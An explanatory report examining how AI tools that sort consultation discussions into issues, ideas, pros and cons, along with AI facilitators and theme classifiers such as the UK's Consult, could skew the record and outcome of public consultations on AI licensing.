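# Can an AI that sorts a public discussion into issues, ideas, pros and cons tilt its outcome? The case of consultations on AI governance

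## What does a system that sorts a discussion into issues, ideas, pros and cons do?

In a public consultation, a government or another body asks people for their views before it makes a decision. Some consultations collect letters or survey answers, while others run as online discussions, where participants also read and answer one another. Large consultations produce more text than anybody can comfortably read. According to Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes*, this overload leads people to post ideas that are already there and to stop responding to others, and it makes the result hard for the local authority to evaluate.

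A discussion classifier is software that reads a discussion and labels each contribution, or each sentence, as an issue, an idea, a pro or a con. It produces a structured list or map called an argument record. The officials who write the final report can work from this record, and so can an AI facilitator, which is an AI system that posts in the discussion to prompt, summarise or guide it. Anyone who reads the record instead of the discussion relies on it to learn what people proposed and why. The worry is that errors leaning in one direction would tilt the record, that is, shift it systematically towards some options, whether or not anybody intended it.

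### The four labels

The scheme comes from the Issue-Based Information System (IBIS), which Kunz and Rittel set out in 1970. An issue is a question the group has to settle, and an idea is a possible answer to it. Pros and cons are reasons for and against an idea. The result looks like a tree, with an issue at the root, competing ideas branching from it, and pros and cons branching from each idea.

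People can do this sorting themselves. On the Deliberatorium, a discussion platform that Behrendt and colleagues describe, participants label their posts, and moderators check each one so that every idea appears only once. Participants can also attach a pro or con to another argument, which lets them rebut a reason without attacking the idea it supports. Researchers are now trying to have a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that powers chatbots, do the sorting. In one project that the survey covers, the model picks out the questions, proposed solutions and arguments in a participant's free-text reply and places them on the map.

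The software can often recognise an issue or an idea from the sentence alone. To label a sentence a pro or a con, it must also identify what the sentence supports or opposes, because the same words can support one option and count against its rival.

Much ordinary discussion also fits none of the four labels. *Point of Order* (2025), a paper on modelling speakers in civic meetings, uses more than a dozen tags, including asking for clarification, citing a statute, ranking the issues by urgency, and plain agreement with another speaker. "I agree with her" adds no new reason, so it is neither a pro nor an idea. Such statements do show how much support a point has, but a record of issues, ideas, pros and cons loses that information unless the software counts supporters separately.

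### A short discussion about licensing

The United States is debating whether developers of the largest AI models should need a government licence. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a draft bill that would in effect create permits for work on "advanced" AI. A new department could define that term and move the threshold as the technology changes. The bill would also pause advanced development until federal safety rules exist, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

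The ten sentences below come from an imaginary consultation on the same question, with labels a careful human reader might give them. A "training run" is the computation that produces a model.

| No. | Sentence | Label | Attaches to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Should developers of the largest AI models need a licence? | Issue | (root) |
| 2 | A national regulator should license every training run above a set amount of computing power. | Idea | 1 |
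| 3 | The regulator could then inspect a safety plan before training starts. | Pro | 2 |
| 4 | Licensing would shield the richest companies from competition. | Con | 2 |
| 5 | Skip the licence and make developers pay for any damage their models cause. | Idea | 1 |
| 6 | A bankrupt company pays for nothing. | Con | 5 |
| 7 | No start-up could afford the application. | Con | 2 |
| 8 | Who would set the threshold, and who could move it? | Issue | 2, which raises it |
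| 9 | Universities should be exempt, because they could never pay the fee. | Idea and pro | 1, with the reason attached to the exemption |
| 10 | I do not trust the organisers to publish what we write here. | None | Nothing |

Sentence 9 fits two labels because it proposes an exemption and gives a reason for it, which also counts against a licence without exemptions. The scheme has no label for an amendment, so the exemption has to be recorded as a separate idea that competes with the licence it was meant to improve. Sentence 10 is about the consultation itself. Organisers would probably want to know about it, but it fits no label because it doesn't pose the question under discussion, answer it, or give a reason for or against an answer.

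### From raw text to a prompt

The system first splits the text into spans that each do something in an argument. *ArgBench* (2026), a collection of tests for language models on argument tasks, uses the standard name for this step, unit segmentation. A span can be shorter or longer than a sentence. Cutting sentence 9 at "because" gives an idea and a pro, but a system that treats every sentence as one span has to label the sentence as only one of them.

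The next step is labelling, often combined with filtering. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns a text into a diagram of premises and conclusions. Its labels differ from the four here, but the operations are much the same. The model first lists the parts of the text that contribute to an argument and leaves out the rest, and later steps build the diagram from that list. Sentence 10, about distrust of the organisers, would very likely be left out in the first step, and no later step would restore it. Earlier systems used fewer categories. For example, Romberg and Conrad (2021) sorted the argumentative passages in German municipal consultations into major positions and premises.

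When the system links pieces, it decides which claim each reason supports or attacks. *ArgBench* separates detecting that two pieces are related from identifying whether the relation is support or attack. Pirozelli and colleagues have the model find the main conclusion, then ask it which pieces support or attack that conclusion, then repeat the question for each of those pieces. Because each question covers only one target, some pieces end up attached to nothing. An optional extra pass revisits them, and without it the diagram is typically missing pieces and more broken up.

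In the licensing discussion, the sentence about the bankrupt company can be a pro or a con, depending on which idea the software links it to. It is a con when linked to the liability idea. The software could easily link it to licensing instead and file it as a pro, because a check before training is worth more when nobody will be able to pay afterwards. Both readings make sense, but a reader of the finished record sees only the one that the software selected.

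Then the software merges duplicates, which requires judging what counts as the same point. Sentences 4 and 7 both suggest that licensing favours big companies, so the software might combine them. But a lower application fee would answer the complaint about start-ups and do much less about the complaint that licences protect incumbents.

*Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery* (Shi and Cocarascu, 2026) gives a real case of the same difficulty. It studies key point analysis, the task of reducing many arguments to a short list with a count for each entry. An existing dataset listed five key points in favour of making routine child vaccination mandatory. An annotator cut them to two, that vaccination saves lives and that children should not suffer preventable diseases. The annotator merged the points about protecting others and stopping the spread of disease into "saves lives". That is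 defensible as a summary, but the topic was whether vaccination should be mandatory, and harm to other people is a common reason for requiring something of parents instead of recommending it.

Annotators judged that nearly half of the key points listed in the test data could be removed without losing a distinct idea. Shi and Cocarascu also examined the arguments that had no key point, around 9 to 10% of those in the dataset. When annotators rechecked these arguments on one topic, they confirmed that only about a third fit no listed key point. The others belonged under one but had not been matched to it.

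The display step presents the labelled and linked pieces in a form such as an outline, a tree or a ranked list with counts. The software may also change the wording. The pipeline of Pirozelli and colleagues has an optional step that rewrites each piece so that it makes sense on its own, and another that supplies premises the speaker left unstated. Students analysing textbook arguments often need to see the unstated premise, but in a consultation this step would add to the record a claim that no participant had made. The researchers also found that results varied considerably between runs on the same text, so processing a discussion a second time can produce a different map.

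In the last step, an AI facilitator can look for gaps in the record and ask participants to fill them. In the licensing example, the liability idea has a con but no pro, so the obvious prompt is a request for advantages of making developers pay for damage. The licence already has a pro and two cons, so the facilitator might not ask about it. If the facilitator asked about the threshold instead, it would direct the same people to the details of licensing. Replies go back to the start of the process, where the software splits and labels them.

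### D-Agree

D-Agree is the platform that most directly combines these steps with an AI facilitator. Its participants exchange text messages online with one another and with a conversational AI. The description here follows Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles (2025), who tested a different system of their own in *From Divergence to Consensus* and took their account of D-Agree from other researchers' papers.

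According to that account, D-Agree's AI follows the IBIS scheme. It breaks the dialogue down into issues, ideas, pros and cons, and uses the result to guide participants towards consensus. It can also summarise the discussion, draw its structure, and post messages that adapt to what people have written. Guiding a group to agreement is different from faithfully recording where it disagrees, and a government that asks for views on AI licences may need the record of disagreement more.

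Researchers have used the platform in Afghanistan and Japan. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles cite six studies, all with Ito as an author. The studies cover sustainability issues in Kabul, discussions in five Afghan cities, the platform's social influence in Japan, a comparison between Afghanistan and Japan, solidarity in the Ukraine conflict, and women's participation in online debates in culturally conservative settings. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles summarize what the studies say about consensus, participation and influence, but don't mention whether the AI labelled sentences correctly.

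According to the same account, Dong, another researcher in the field, raises two objections. The first is that the discussion environment is not inclusive enough because it ignores various characteristics of the participants, which leads to insufficient discussions. The second is that messages from IBIS-based agents do not sound natural enough, so people engage less and the conversation does not flow. Dong, Ding and Ito proposed an LLM-based facilitator instead, compared the two approaches, and judged theirs more effective.

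The study compared GPT-3.5, now a very old model, with IBIS-based agents, not with people. *Human and LLM Facilitation in Collaborative Design Meetings* (2026) classifies the study as a system design, which specifies when the agent should speak and how to control the model, and notes that it does not compare the agent's wording with a human facilitator's. LLMs and the four labels can also be used together. Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles also describe a brainstorming tool in which Nomura and colleagues combined the two.

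Dong's objections are reasonable, but they don't address the record. Better prose would fix the stiff messages, but it would not correct a con that the software had attached to the wrong idea, and it might make a misleading prompt harder to notice.

### Related tools that supply much of the evidence

Only a small part of the evidence on whether these systems can tilt an outcome comes from studies of systems that use all four labels and a facilitator. Much of the rest concerns three related kinds of tool, each of which performs some of the same steps.

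A theme classifier draws up a list of themes from consultation responses and assigns each response to one or more of them. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes one such tool, a British government system in which officials edit the list before the software applies it. A theme is less specific than a label in an argument record. "Cost to small firms" could cover a demand for subsidies, a complaint about liability insurance, or sentence 7, and it doesn't show which proposal the cost counts against. Results from theme classifiers therefore apply fairly well to omission, where a point that someone made is missing from the record, but poorly to errors in linking.

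Summarisers turn hundreds of comments into a page or a paragraph of prose, or in the case of the Habermas Machine, into a statement that a divided group might endorse. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces a test set of 3,000 opinions to measure how well 18 language models summarise. A summariser has to choose what to keep, much as a discussion classifier does when it filters and merges. It also has more freedom over framing, the effect of how a point is worded, labelled or placed. For example, it can put a minority view in a subordinate clause or call it a "concern". An argument record that keeps participants' own sentences gives the software less freedom over framing, though the rewriting step restores some of it.

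Conversational facilitators post in the discussion, with or without a labelled record to draw on. Korre, Tsirmpas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Facilitation of Online Discussions in the LLM Era*, distinguish facilitation from moderation, which in computer science usually means flagging or removing unwanted posts. Facilitators also summarise key points, balance participation and help people improve what they have written. Evidence about them is relevant to the last step, prompting, which can reach nearly every participant. In the experiment in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 99% of participants in one version and all of them in the other received at least one message from the AI.

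The system that Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles themselves tested is also a conversational facilitator. An LLM drafts a proposal from the participants' opinions, and they accept or reject it. After a rejection, the model can clarify, summarise, stress common ground or suggest a compromise in its next attempt. Its fifth option is to rephrase the question, or shift its focus, "to make it more agreeable or clearer". This lets the facilitator rewrite what would be labelled the issue. For example, a consultation that opened by asking whether developers should need a licence could end up discussing how to make licences workable.

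### Recall, precision and F1

Researchers score all these kinds of classifiers with the same few measures. Recall is the share of the items present that the system finds. Precision is the share of the system's reported items that are actually present.

Suppose a longer version of the licensing discussion contains ten cons. The classifier reports eight, and six of those are among the ten. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score combines the two as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays low if either number is low. It runs from 0 to 1:

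F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) ≈ 0.67

If the two numbers were swapped, so that precision was 0.60 and recall 0.75, F1 would still be 0.67. But the effect on a consultation would be different. By checking the entries, a reader can spot the sentences wrongly listed as cons when precision is low, but not the objections left out when recall is low. Tilt also depends on whether the four missing cons were spread across the ideas or all concerned the same one, and none of the three numbers measures that.

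The scores also depend on what counts as a match. On 42 short arguments from a textbook, Pirozelli and colleagues found that their system identified the argumentative passages with a precision of 80% and a recall of 73%. Some of the shortfall came from passages that the textbook's author had split in two but the system had kept whole. On standard datasets, where a passage counted only if it matched the reference exactly, F1 was 60% for medical abstracts and 33% for student essays. They attributed these poor results largely to the strict matching.

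"Really present" means present according to the human labels used as the answer key. When Shi and Cocarascu had annotators check the groupings in the dataset's own key, the annotators agreed that an argument expressed the reasoning of its assigned key point in 68% of cases. They agreed in 86% of cases for groupings made by an off-the-shelf LLM, yet the LLM would have lost points under conventional scoring wherever it differed from the key.

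## How could a missing or misplaced label change what a group decides?

A labelling error can change the argument record that officials read after the discussion closes. It can also change the discussion while it is under way, if participants see the record or an AI facilitator uses it to write prompts.

### Errors in the finished record

Suppose somebody proposes a temporary licence by writing, "License the big labs, but only until the courts have worked out liability." A system that splits the sentence at the comma may record "License the big labs" as the idea and drop the rest. The record would then wrongly list this person as a supporter of permanent licensing.

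Labelling goes wrong most easily when a sentence's form hides its function. For example, people often phrase objections as questions. When an opponent of licensing writes "How would a start-up ever afford this?", the sentence is a con but looks like an issue. If the software labels it as an issue, the record will show a question about how to help start-ups pay instead of an objection to the licence. The natural answers are subsidies and lower fees, and both assume that there will be a licence.

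A challenge to the question itself is even harder to place. Suppose the organisers choose as the root issue whether developers should need a licence, and a participant replies that nobody should train such models at all. The reply disputes the assumption that some training should be allowed. The software may leave it unlabelled, in which case it disappears from the sorted discussion. Or the software may label it a con of licensing, which makes a participant who wanted stricter regulation appear to oppose regulation. Recording a ban as a separate idea would keep the proposal visible, but readers would see it as another answer to the organisers' question and might miss the objection to the question itself.

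When two ideas compete, linking a con to the wrong one shifts the difference between their counts by two. If each idea has five cons and the software moves one to the other idea, the record shows four cons under one and six under the other. Misreading a pro as a con has a similar effect on a single idea, because it removes a pro and adds a con.

Merging ideas can remove an option without leaving any sign that it's missing. New proposals tend to resemble old ones because people build them from parts that others have suggested. Suppose a few participants want registration, under which developers must tell the regulator about a training run but don't need its permission. Their posts would share most of their vocabulary with the posts about licensing. If the software merges the two ideas, registration disappears and its supporters are counted as supporters of licensing. A test of labelling recall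 wouldn't detect this error, because every one of those posts is correctly labelled "idea".

### Unequal recall and the balance of arguments

Suppose participants make 20 arguments for a proposal and 20 against it, and the software has a recall of 0.9 for pros and 0.7 for cons. On average it records 18 pros and 14 cons, so 56% of the recorded arguments are favourable even though the discussion was evenly split. A developer who published only the overall recall of 0.8 (32 out of 40) would hide the difference between pros and cons. If the software filed the six missing cons as pros instead of dropping them, the record would show 24 pros and 14 cons.

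Recall could differ in this way if supporters tend to write "this would help because" while opponents use sarcasm or tell a story, but it could just as well differ in the opposite direction.

The same arithmetic gives the point at which a majority flips. With P pros and C cons, and recall r_P and r_C, the record shows more pros than cons whenever

r_P × P > r_C × C, or equivalently C / P < r_P / r_C

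Here r_P / r_C is 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29. A discussion with 20 pros and 25 cons would on average yield 18 pros and 17.5 cons, so a majority of cons would look like a tie. A two-to-one majority would shrink but survive, with 20 pros and 40 cons becoming 18 and 28.

A gap between the numbers of recorded pros and cons is evidence that the software is tilted only if it recurs in the same direction. A single record with 18 pros and 14 cons doesn't prove tilt. If recall were 0.8 on both sides and errors were independent, chance alone would produce a gap of four or more, in either direction, in about one in six discussions of this size.

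High accuracy does little to prevent labelling errors from changing what a group decides. Some researchers sort large collections of text to learn what share falls into each category. Hopkins and King warn in *A Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* (2010) that a method can classify a high percentage of documents correctly and still be hugely biased when it estimates those shares.

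In an invented example, a discussion contains 1,000 arguments, 900 pros and 100 cons. One program labels every pro correctly but labels half the cons as pros. It is right 95% of the time, yet it halves the reported share of cons, from 10% to 5%. Another program mislabels 50 pros as cons and 50 cons as pros. It is right only 90% of the time, but it reports the correct share because its errors cancel. Jerzak, King and Strezhnev (2022) make the related point in *An Improved Method of Automated Nonparametric Content Analysis for Social Science* that classifying texts and then counting them can produce more biased shares even as the percentage of correct labels rises.

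Both papers favour estimating the share of documents in each category without classifying each document. Hopkins and King obtained approximately unbiased estimates this way even where the best classifier performed poorly. This method could correct a bar chart of support and opposition but not an argument record, because each argument still needs its own label and place on the map.

Whether a skewed count matters depends on how people read it. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe a rule of thumb that readers may learn from experience, that length is a sign of strength because strong messages are often long and detailed. They cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who apparently relied on such rules agreed more with messages containing nine arguments than with those containing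 three.

The evidence is mixed, however. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* (1987) cites earlier research suggesting that extra arguments help when readers have little stake in the topic, but that when readers have a large stake, the effect depends on how good the arguments are. The researchers then compared nine arguments with three, giving some students a real stake by letting them vote on their final examination questions. They found no significant main effect on anything they measured. Nine to three is also a far larger difference than 18 to 14, so these experiments don't establish that an official who sees the tilted record will lean towards the pros.

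### How an option disappears

A careful reader can discount a lopsided count but cannot weigh an option that is absent. Suppose k people mention an option and the software finds each mention with probability r. If the errors are independent, so that missing one mention makes it no likelier to miss the next, the probability that the option is absent from the record is

(1 − r)^k

With r = 0.75, this is 25% for an option that one person mentions, about 6% for two mentions and about 1.6% for three, so repetition seems to offer good protection.

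In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because people who agree often use the same words, perhaps taken from a campaign group or an earlier post. If the software fails to recognise a phrase once, it will probably fail again. In the extreme case, where every supporter pastes the same sentence and the software treats all the copies alike, an option with a thousand supporters has the same 25% chance of disappearing as an option with one. Software that merges identical posts before labelling them has the same weakness.

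Most discussions probably fall between these extremes. Suppose half the options come in familiar wording, which the software recognises with probability 0.95, and half in unfamiliar wording, which it recognises with probability 0.55. Average recall is still 0.75, but the average chance of losing an option is now

½ × 0.05^k + ½ × 0.45^k

| People who mention the option | Independent errors | Half familiar, half unfamiliar wording | Identical wording |
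|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 10.3% | 25% |
| 3 | 1.6% | 4.6% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 25% |

With three mentions, the loss is nearly three times what the independent formula predicts, and with five it is more than nine times. For any k of two or more, the average loss is higher than the loss at average recall whenever recall varies between options, because the curve (1 − r)^k bends upwards (an instance of Jensen's inequality).

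The risk of losing an option also depends on its wording, which the average doesn't show. An option mentioned three times disappears about 9% of the time if its wording is unfamiliar, and about 0.01% of the time if its wording is familiar. People who reject the organisers' vocabulary or write in a second language could easily be the ones whose options disappear more often.

Even with equal recall for every option, the software could still drop rarely mentioned options entirely. At a recall of 0.75, an option with 40 mentions keeps about 30 of them and remains prominent, while an option with a single mention has a one-in-four chance of disappearing. If ten different options have one mention each, the software will lose two or three of them on average, and the chance that it loses at least one is 94%. An auditor who compared recall across the options would find no discrimination.

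Display rules can make this worse. Suppose the record lists only ideas with at least two supporters, to keep the page short. An option that three people proposed then drops out if the software finds only one mention or none. If errors are independent, the probability of that is 15.6%, ten times the probability of missing all three mentions.

### Errors during a live discussion

When participants can see the record as it grows, an error affects what they write next. Someone who finds their proposal missing might post it again, which would help, or might conclude that the organisers don't want it. Someone who finds "licensing" on the map and believes it covers registration has no reason to explain the difference, so a wrong merge can discourage the posts that would have exposed it.

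An AI facilitator can enlarge a small error much faster. Suppose ideas A and B have 10 supporting arguments each, and the software has found 9 for A and 7 for B. The facilitator asks for more on A because it seems to have drawn more arguments, and participants respond with 10 new ones. The posts now contain 20 arguments for A and 10 for B. If the software still finds the same share of each idea's arguments, it records 18 for A and 7 for B.

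A's share has risen from 50% to 67% in the posts and to 72% in the record. An auditor who compares the record with the posts can detect only the difference between 67% and 72%. Most of the shift, from 50% to 67%, is in what people wrote, so correcting every label at the end would not undo it.

A facilitator that tries to fill gaps would push the discussion the other way. It would ask about B, which seems short of support, and the same ten replies would leave B with 20 arguments in the posts and A with 10. Because B was never short of arguments, a prompt that looks fair would create an imbalance. The number of replies is invented, and real participants may ignore a prompt or answer a different question.

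Dropping an idea also has a larger effect on the first day of a discussion than on the last. The record loses an entry either way, but when the software drops an idea on the first day, the facilitator never asks about it, so it misses the replies those questions would have drawn.

### Keeping a matter off the agenda

Political scientists have studied how issues are kept out of town politics. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) argued that researchers who looked for power only where somebody was making a decision overlooked "nondecision-making". This is the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, institutions and procedures.

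Their fuller definition doesn't require a manipulator. A nondecision-making situation exists when dominant values, accepted rules, existing power relations or the instruments of force effectively prevent a grievance from becoming an issue that calls for a decision. This differs from deciding not to act, as a council does when it debates a ban and rejects it. If a classifier leaves every call for a ban unlabelled, officials who rely on the record never hear of the ban and so make no decision about it, even though nobody intended that.

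Bachrach and Baratz argued that a researcher can observe a suppressed issue and the bias that suppresses it. They were answering the objection that a nondecision is a non-event and therefore impossible to observe. Both are fairly easy to observe in a consultation if the original posts survive, since anyone can search them for proposals missing from the record.

But their own example, from Vidich and Bensman's study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale, shows a limit to this method. The town's school administrators had basic grievances but kept them to themselves because they knew that rural values prevailed there, that the town traditionally settled every issue unanimously, and that few of its leaders were professionals. A search of the records of the town's debates would probably have found no trace of these grievances. In the same way, comparing posts with the record will reveal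 a challenge that the software dropped, but not one that a participant withheld after watching the software drop somebody else's.

Bachrach and Baratz held that one party has power over another only when the two are in conflict and one complies because it fears a sanction. A classifier doesn't threaten participants with sanctions, so by this definition it has no power over them. Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a nondecision still applies, because it concerns whether an issue reaches the people who decide.

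A misplaced label can also narrow a conflict without hiding it, as when the software files a general objection to AI development under one detail of one licence. Miller (2007), in *The Representational Biases of Federalism*, recalls Schattschneider's claim from 1960 that every change in the scope of a political conflict has a bias. Schattschneider thought that local conflicts tend to exclude people, while national ones can bring excluded groups in. Miller answers that it is an empirical question which interests can enter which venue. Likewise, a label that narrows a question probably changes who benefits, but nobody can tell in which direction without looking at the case.

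### The order in which a group takes its choices

Even when a list of options is complete, the order in which a group compares them can influence its decision. Plott and Levine faced this problem as members of a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft. Preliminary meetings had cut the possibilities from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, about which members held strong and conflicting opinions. The club was to decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that within some range of circumstances, controlling the agenda alone appears to be enough to control a group's decision. They did not yet know how wide that range was or exactly which principles explained the influence.

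The placement of one sentence can have this effect. Suppose 30 people have to choose between a licence for everyone, a licence that exempts universities, and liability for damage, and that they rank the options as follows:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | Full licence | Licence with exemption | Liability |
| 10 people | Licence with exemption | Liability | Full licence |
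| 10 people | Liability | Full licence | Licence with exemption |

The full licence beats the licence with an exemption, the licence with an exemption beats liability, and liability beats the full licence, each by 20 votes to 10.

If the record lists the exemption as a detail of licensing, the group will naturally settle the form of the licence first. The full licence wins that vote and then loses to liability. If the record lists the exemption as a separate idea at the end, the same group with the same preferences compares the full licence with liability first. Liability wins that vote and then loses to the licence with an exemption.

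People who anticipate the later vote might vote differently in the first. When the group votes first on the form of the licence, supporters of the full licence can back the exemption to stop liability from winning, and the licence with an exemption then wins. When the vote on the exemption comes last, supporters of liability can foresee that liability would lose to the licence with an exemption, so they back the full licence, which wins. Foresight changes which option each placement favours, but placement still determines the result.

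Theorists have disagreed about how much such foresight limits an agenda setter. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) describes a large body of work holding that the setter is almost a dictator if everyone votes sincerely but much weaker if everyone votes strategically. That work assumed one special type of agenda. Agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when the analysis includes all the types that common parliamentary practice allows.

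*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) presents a stronger result. In its model, the setter makes a series of proposals, adapting each to whatever earlier votes have left in place. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium (every pattern of play in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone), even though the voters are sophisticated and she cannot commit to future proposals. The result depends on a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough.

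These models describe legislatures that hold binding votes and a setter who wants a particular outcome. Most consultations are only advisory, and a faulty classifier has no preferred outcome. The models fit better where a group accepts or rejects a series of proposals, as in the consensus system that Triantafyllopoulos and Kalles tested. An organiser who controlled the proposals in such a system and wanted a particular result would be much more like the setter in Ali and colleagues' model than a faulty classifier is.

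### Framing

Labels and wording can also change how people judge the options that remain. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) uses the term "decision frame" for a person's conception of the available acts, their outcomes, and the conditions that connect them. In an argument record, the ideas correspond to acts and many of the pros and cons describe outcomes, so the software supplies much of the frame.

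In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, respondents imagined an outbreak that would probably kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. Another group of 155 faced the same choice described in terms of deaths, between 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% took the certain option. Tversky and Kahneman had seen the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

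If 600 people are at risk, "this would save 200 people" and "400 people would still die" describe the same outcome, but a list of pros and cons would record the first as a pro and the second as a con. Software that merges them as duplicates has to keep one wording, and if it rewrites participants' sentences, it could turn either wording into the other.

Dividing a subject into separate issues could also change what a group decides. In the same paper, Tversky and Kahneman gave 150 people two choices at once. One was between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of $1,000, and the other was between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, took the sure gain and the risky loss, while 3% chose the opposite pair. Combined, the popular pair offers a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair offers the same chances of winning $250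 and losing $750, so it is $10 better either way. When 86 other people saw these totals, all chose the better pair. If software puts licence fees and exemptions under separate issues, a group that settles them separately could similarly end up with a package it would have rejected as a whole.

Nesting an issue beneath an idea could also lead people to reason as if the idea had already been accepted. Tversky and Kahneman described a two-stage game in which players had a 75% chance of leaving with nothing and a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. Players had to choose between these before the game began, and 74% chose the $30. When the same overall odds were presented in one step, as a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, only 42% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman concluded that players of the two-stage game reasoned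 as if they had already reached the second stage. Similarly, people who spend a week discussing who should set a licensing threshold might begin to reason as if there will be a licence. This is an analogy, since the experiment used gambles with exact odds and involved no discussion.

Druckman (2001) gives a reason not to expect too much from framing. He reviewed the claim that framing effects show citizens to be incompetent and found some isolated cases of incompetence, but he concluded that citizens generally use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way. Also, each respondent in the disease problem saw only one description, whereas a good argument record puts pros and cons side by side.

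That advantage is smaller if merging has left only one idea on the map, because participants then see a debate for and against it instead of a choice between several approaches. Public Agenda's *Beyond Debate* describes research to test whether discussions are more civil and productive when organisers present a range of approaches rather than the usual two-sided debate. If they are, a wrong merge could worsen the discussion as well as the record of it.

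### When a tilted record would not matter

If everyone involved in the decision reads the original posts, a bad record is mostly a nuisance, because they will notice that registration and licensing are different proposals whatever the map shows. In a live discussion, though, they would have to read the posts before responding to prompts, because reading them afterwards cannot supply arguments that nobody wrote.

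Participants with firm views are also hard to move. An industry association that has already settled its position on licensing won't abandon it because the map shows four extra pros. But an official who is new to the subject and reads only the record could still be swayed by them.

Some readers use the record to learn the range of arguments and ignore how often each one appears. Whether the software finds 14 or 18 versions of a familiar objection makes no difference to them. It matters much more if the software misses the only person who raised an unfamiliar objection, though even that matters little if officials already know of it from a draft bill or expert advice.

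These conditions are easiest to meet in small discussions. Twelve people can read all of one another's posts in an evening, but hardly anybody will read all 10,000 responses to a consultation, and undecided readers will depend most on the map.

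## How accurate are the labels, and do human checks catch what is missing?

The recall figures in the examples so far were invented. Most real measurements come from theme classifiers. The most complete are for Consult and the Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT), which the British government built to sort replies to its consultations.

Both work in two stages, first listing the themes and then assigning responses to them. A mistake at the second stage makes the count for one theme too low or too high by one. Missing a theme at the first stage is more serious, because no response can then be counted towards it.

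### Consult and the benefits consultation

Incubator for AI, the government team behind Consult, tested it on Pathways to Work, a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The consultation had 17 questions, and 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to them. Reviewers saw each response with the themes Consult had assigned to it, and changed the tick-boxes where they disagreed.

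In the first phase, two people independently reviewed each response. Policy experts then gave further feedback on the themes. In the second phase, one person reviewed each response. After the consultation closed, the team ran a smaller check to see whether the themes still fitted the late replies. The team calculated an F1 score for each response and averaged the scores. For example, a response scored 0.8 if Consult assigned themes A and B and the reviewer chose A, B and C.

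| Comparison | Responses | Identical themes | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer against another (first phase) | 17,000 | 65% | 0.710 |
| Consult against one reviewer (second phase) | 70,738 | 73% | 0.816 |
| Consult against one reviewer (after closing) | 3,400 | 73% | 0.849 |

The Incubator for AI concluded from the first two rows that Consult's mapping is at least as good as a human process. But the comparison favours Consult because both reviewers started from its labels.

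If two reviewers each keep the machine's labels on 80% of responses, and choose independently which ones to change, the machine matches each reviewer 80% of the time. The reviewers match each other on the 64% of responses that neither changed (0.8 × 0.8) and on at most another 4% that both changed. Their agreement with each other is therefore at most 68%, lower than their agreement with the machine, whatever the quality of its labels. Real reviewers will often correct the same obvious mistakes, which narrows the gap, but the design still favours the machine. The two scores also come from different phases, and the experts gave feedback on the themes between them.

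In the second phase, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498. Incubator for AI takes this to mean that reviewers were more inclined than Consult to include themes. Judged by the reviewers' labels, Consult missed nearly three labels for every one it wrongly applied. The additions also show that people can catch many missing labels when the theme is on the list and the response is in front of them. The median review took 19 seconds, and reviewers spent longer on longer answers.

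Reviewers could also choose "None of the above" for a response that made a substantive point outside the list. They did so for 4.5% of responses, or roughly 3,200. Incubator for AI reasonably infers that the list missed no common theme, but 3,200 responses could contain many uncommon ones. The figure may also be too low, because a reviewer who has ticked one theme has less reason to use the option for a second point that the list doesn't cover.

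To find out whether the corrections would change the headline findings, the team ranked the themes by frequency before and after review. Themes moved half a place on average, and only 4 of 140 moved more than two places. The team left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of the responses to a question, because small changes in a small count can produce large changes in rank. This is sensible, but on a question with 5,000 responses it excludes a theme that 249 people raised. The result is therefore reassuring only about the order of the more common themes.

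The team found no difference in performance by disability status, an obvious check for a consultation about disability benefits. Mean F1 was 0.819 for respondents who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who reported none, and the rates of "None of the above" were 4.41% and 4.39%. The evaluation didn't compare supporters of the reforms with opponents, though that would test for tilt more directly.

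Consult's earlier scores were similar. It had an F1 of 0.76 on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures, and Incubator for AI listed better detection of missing themes among the improvements Consult needed. On a review of the water sector, it scored 0.79 and 0.82 against two groups of reviewers, who scored 0.74 against each other. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* adds that Consult agreed with "one or both" groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Those percentages aren't comparable, because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

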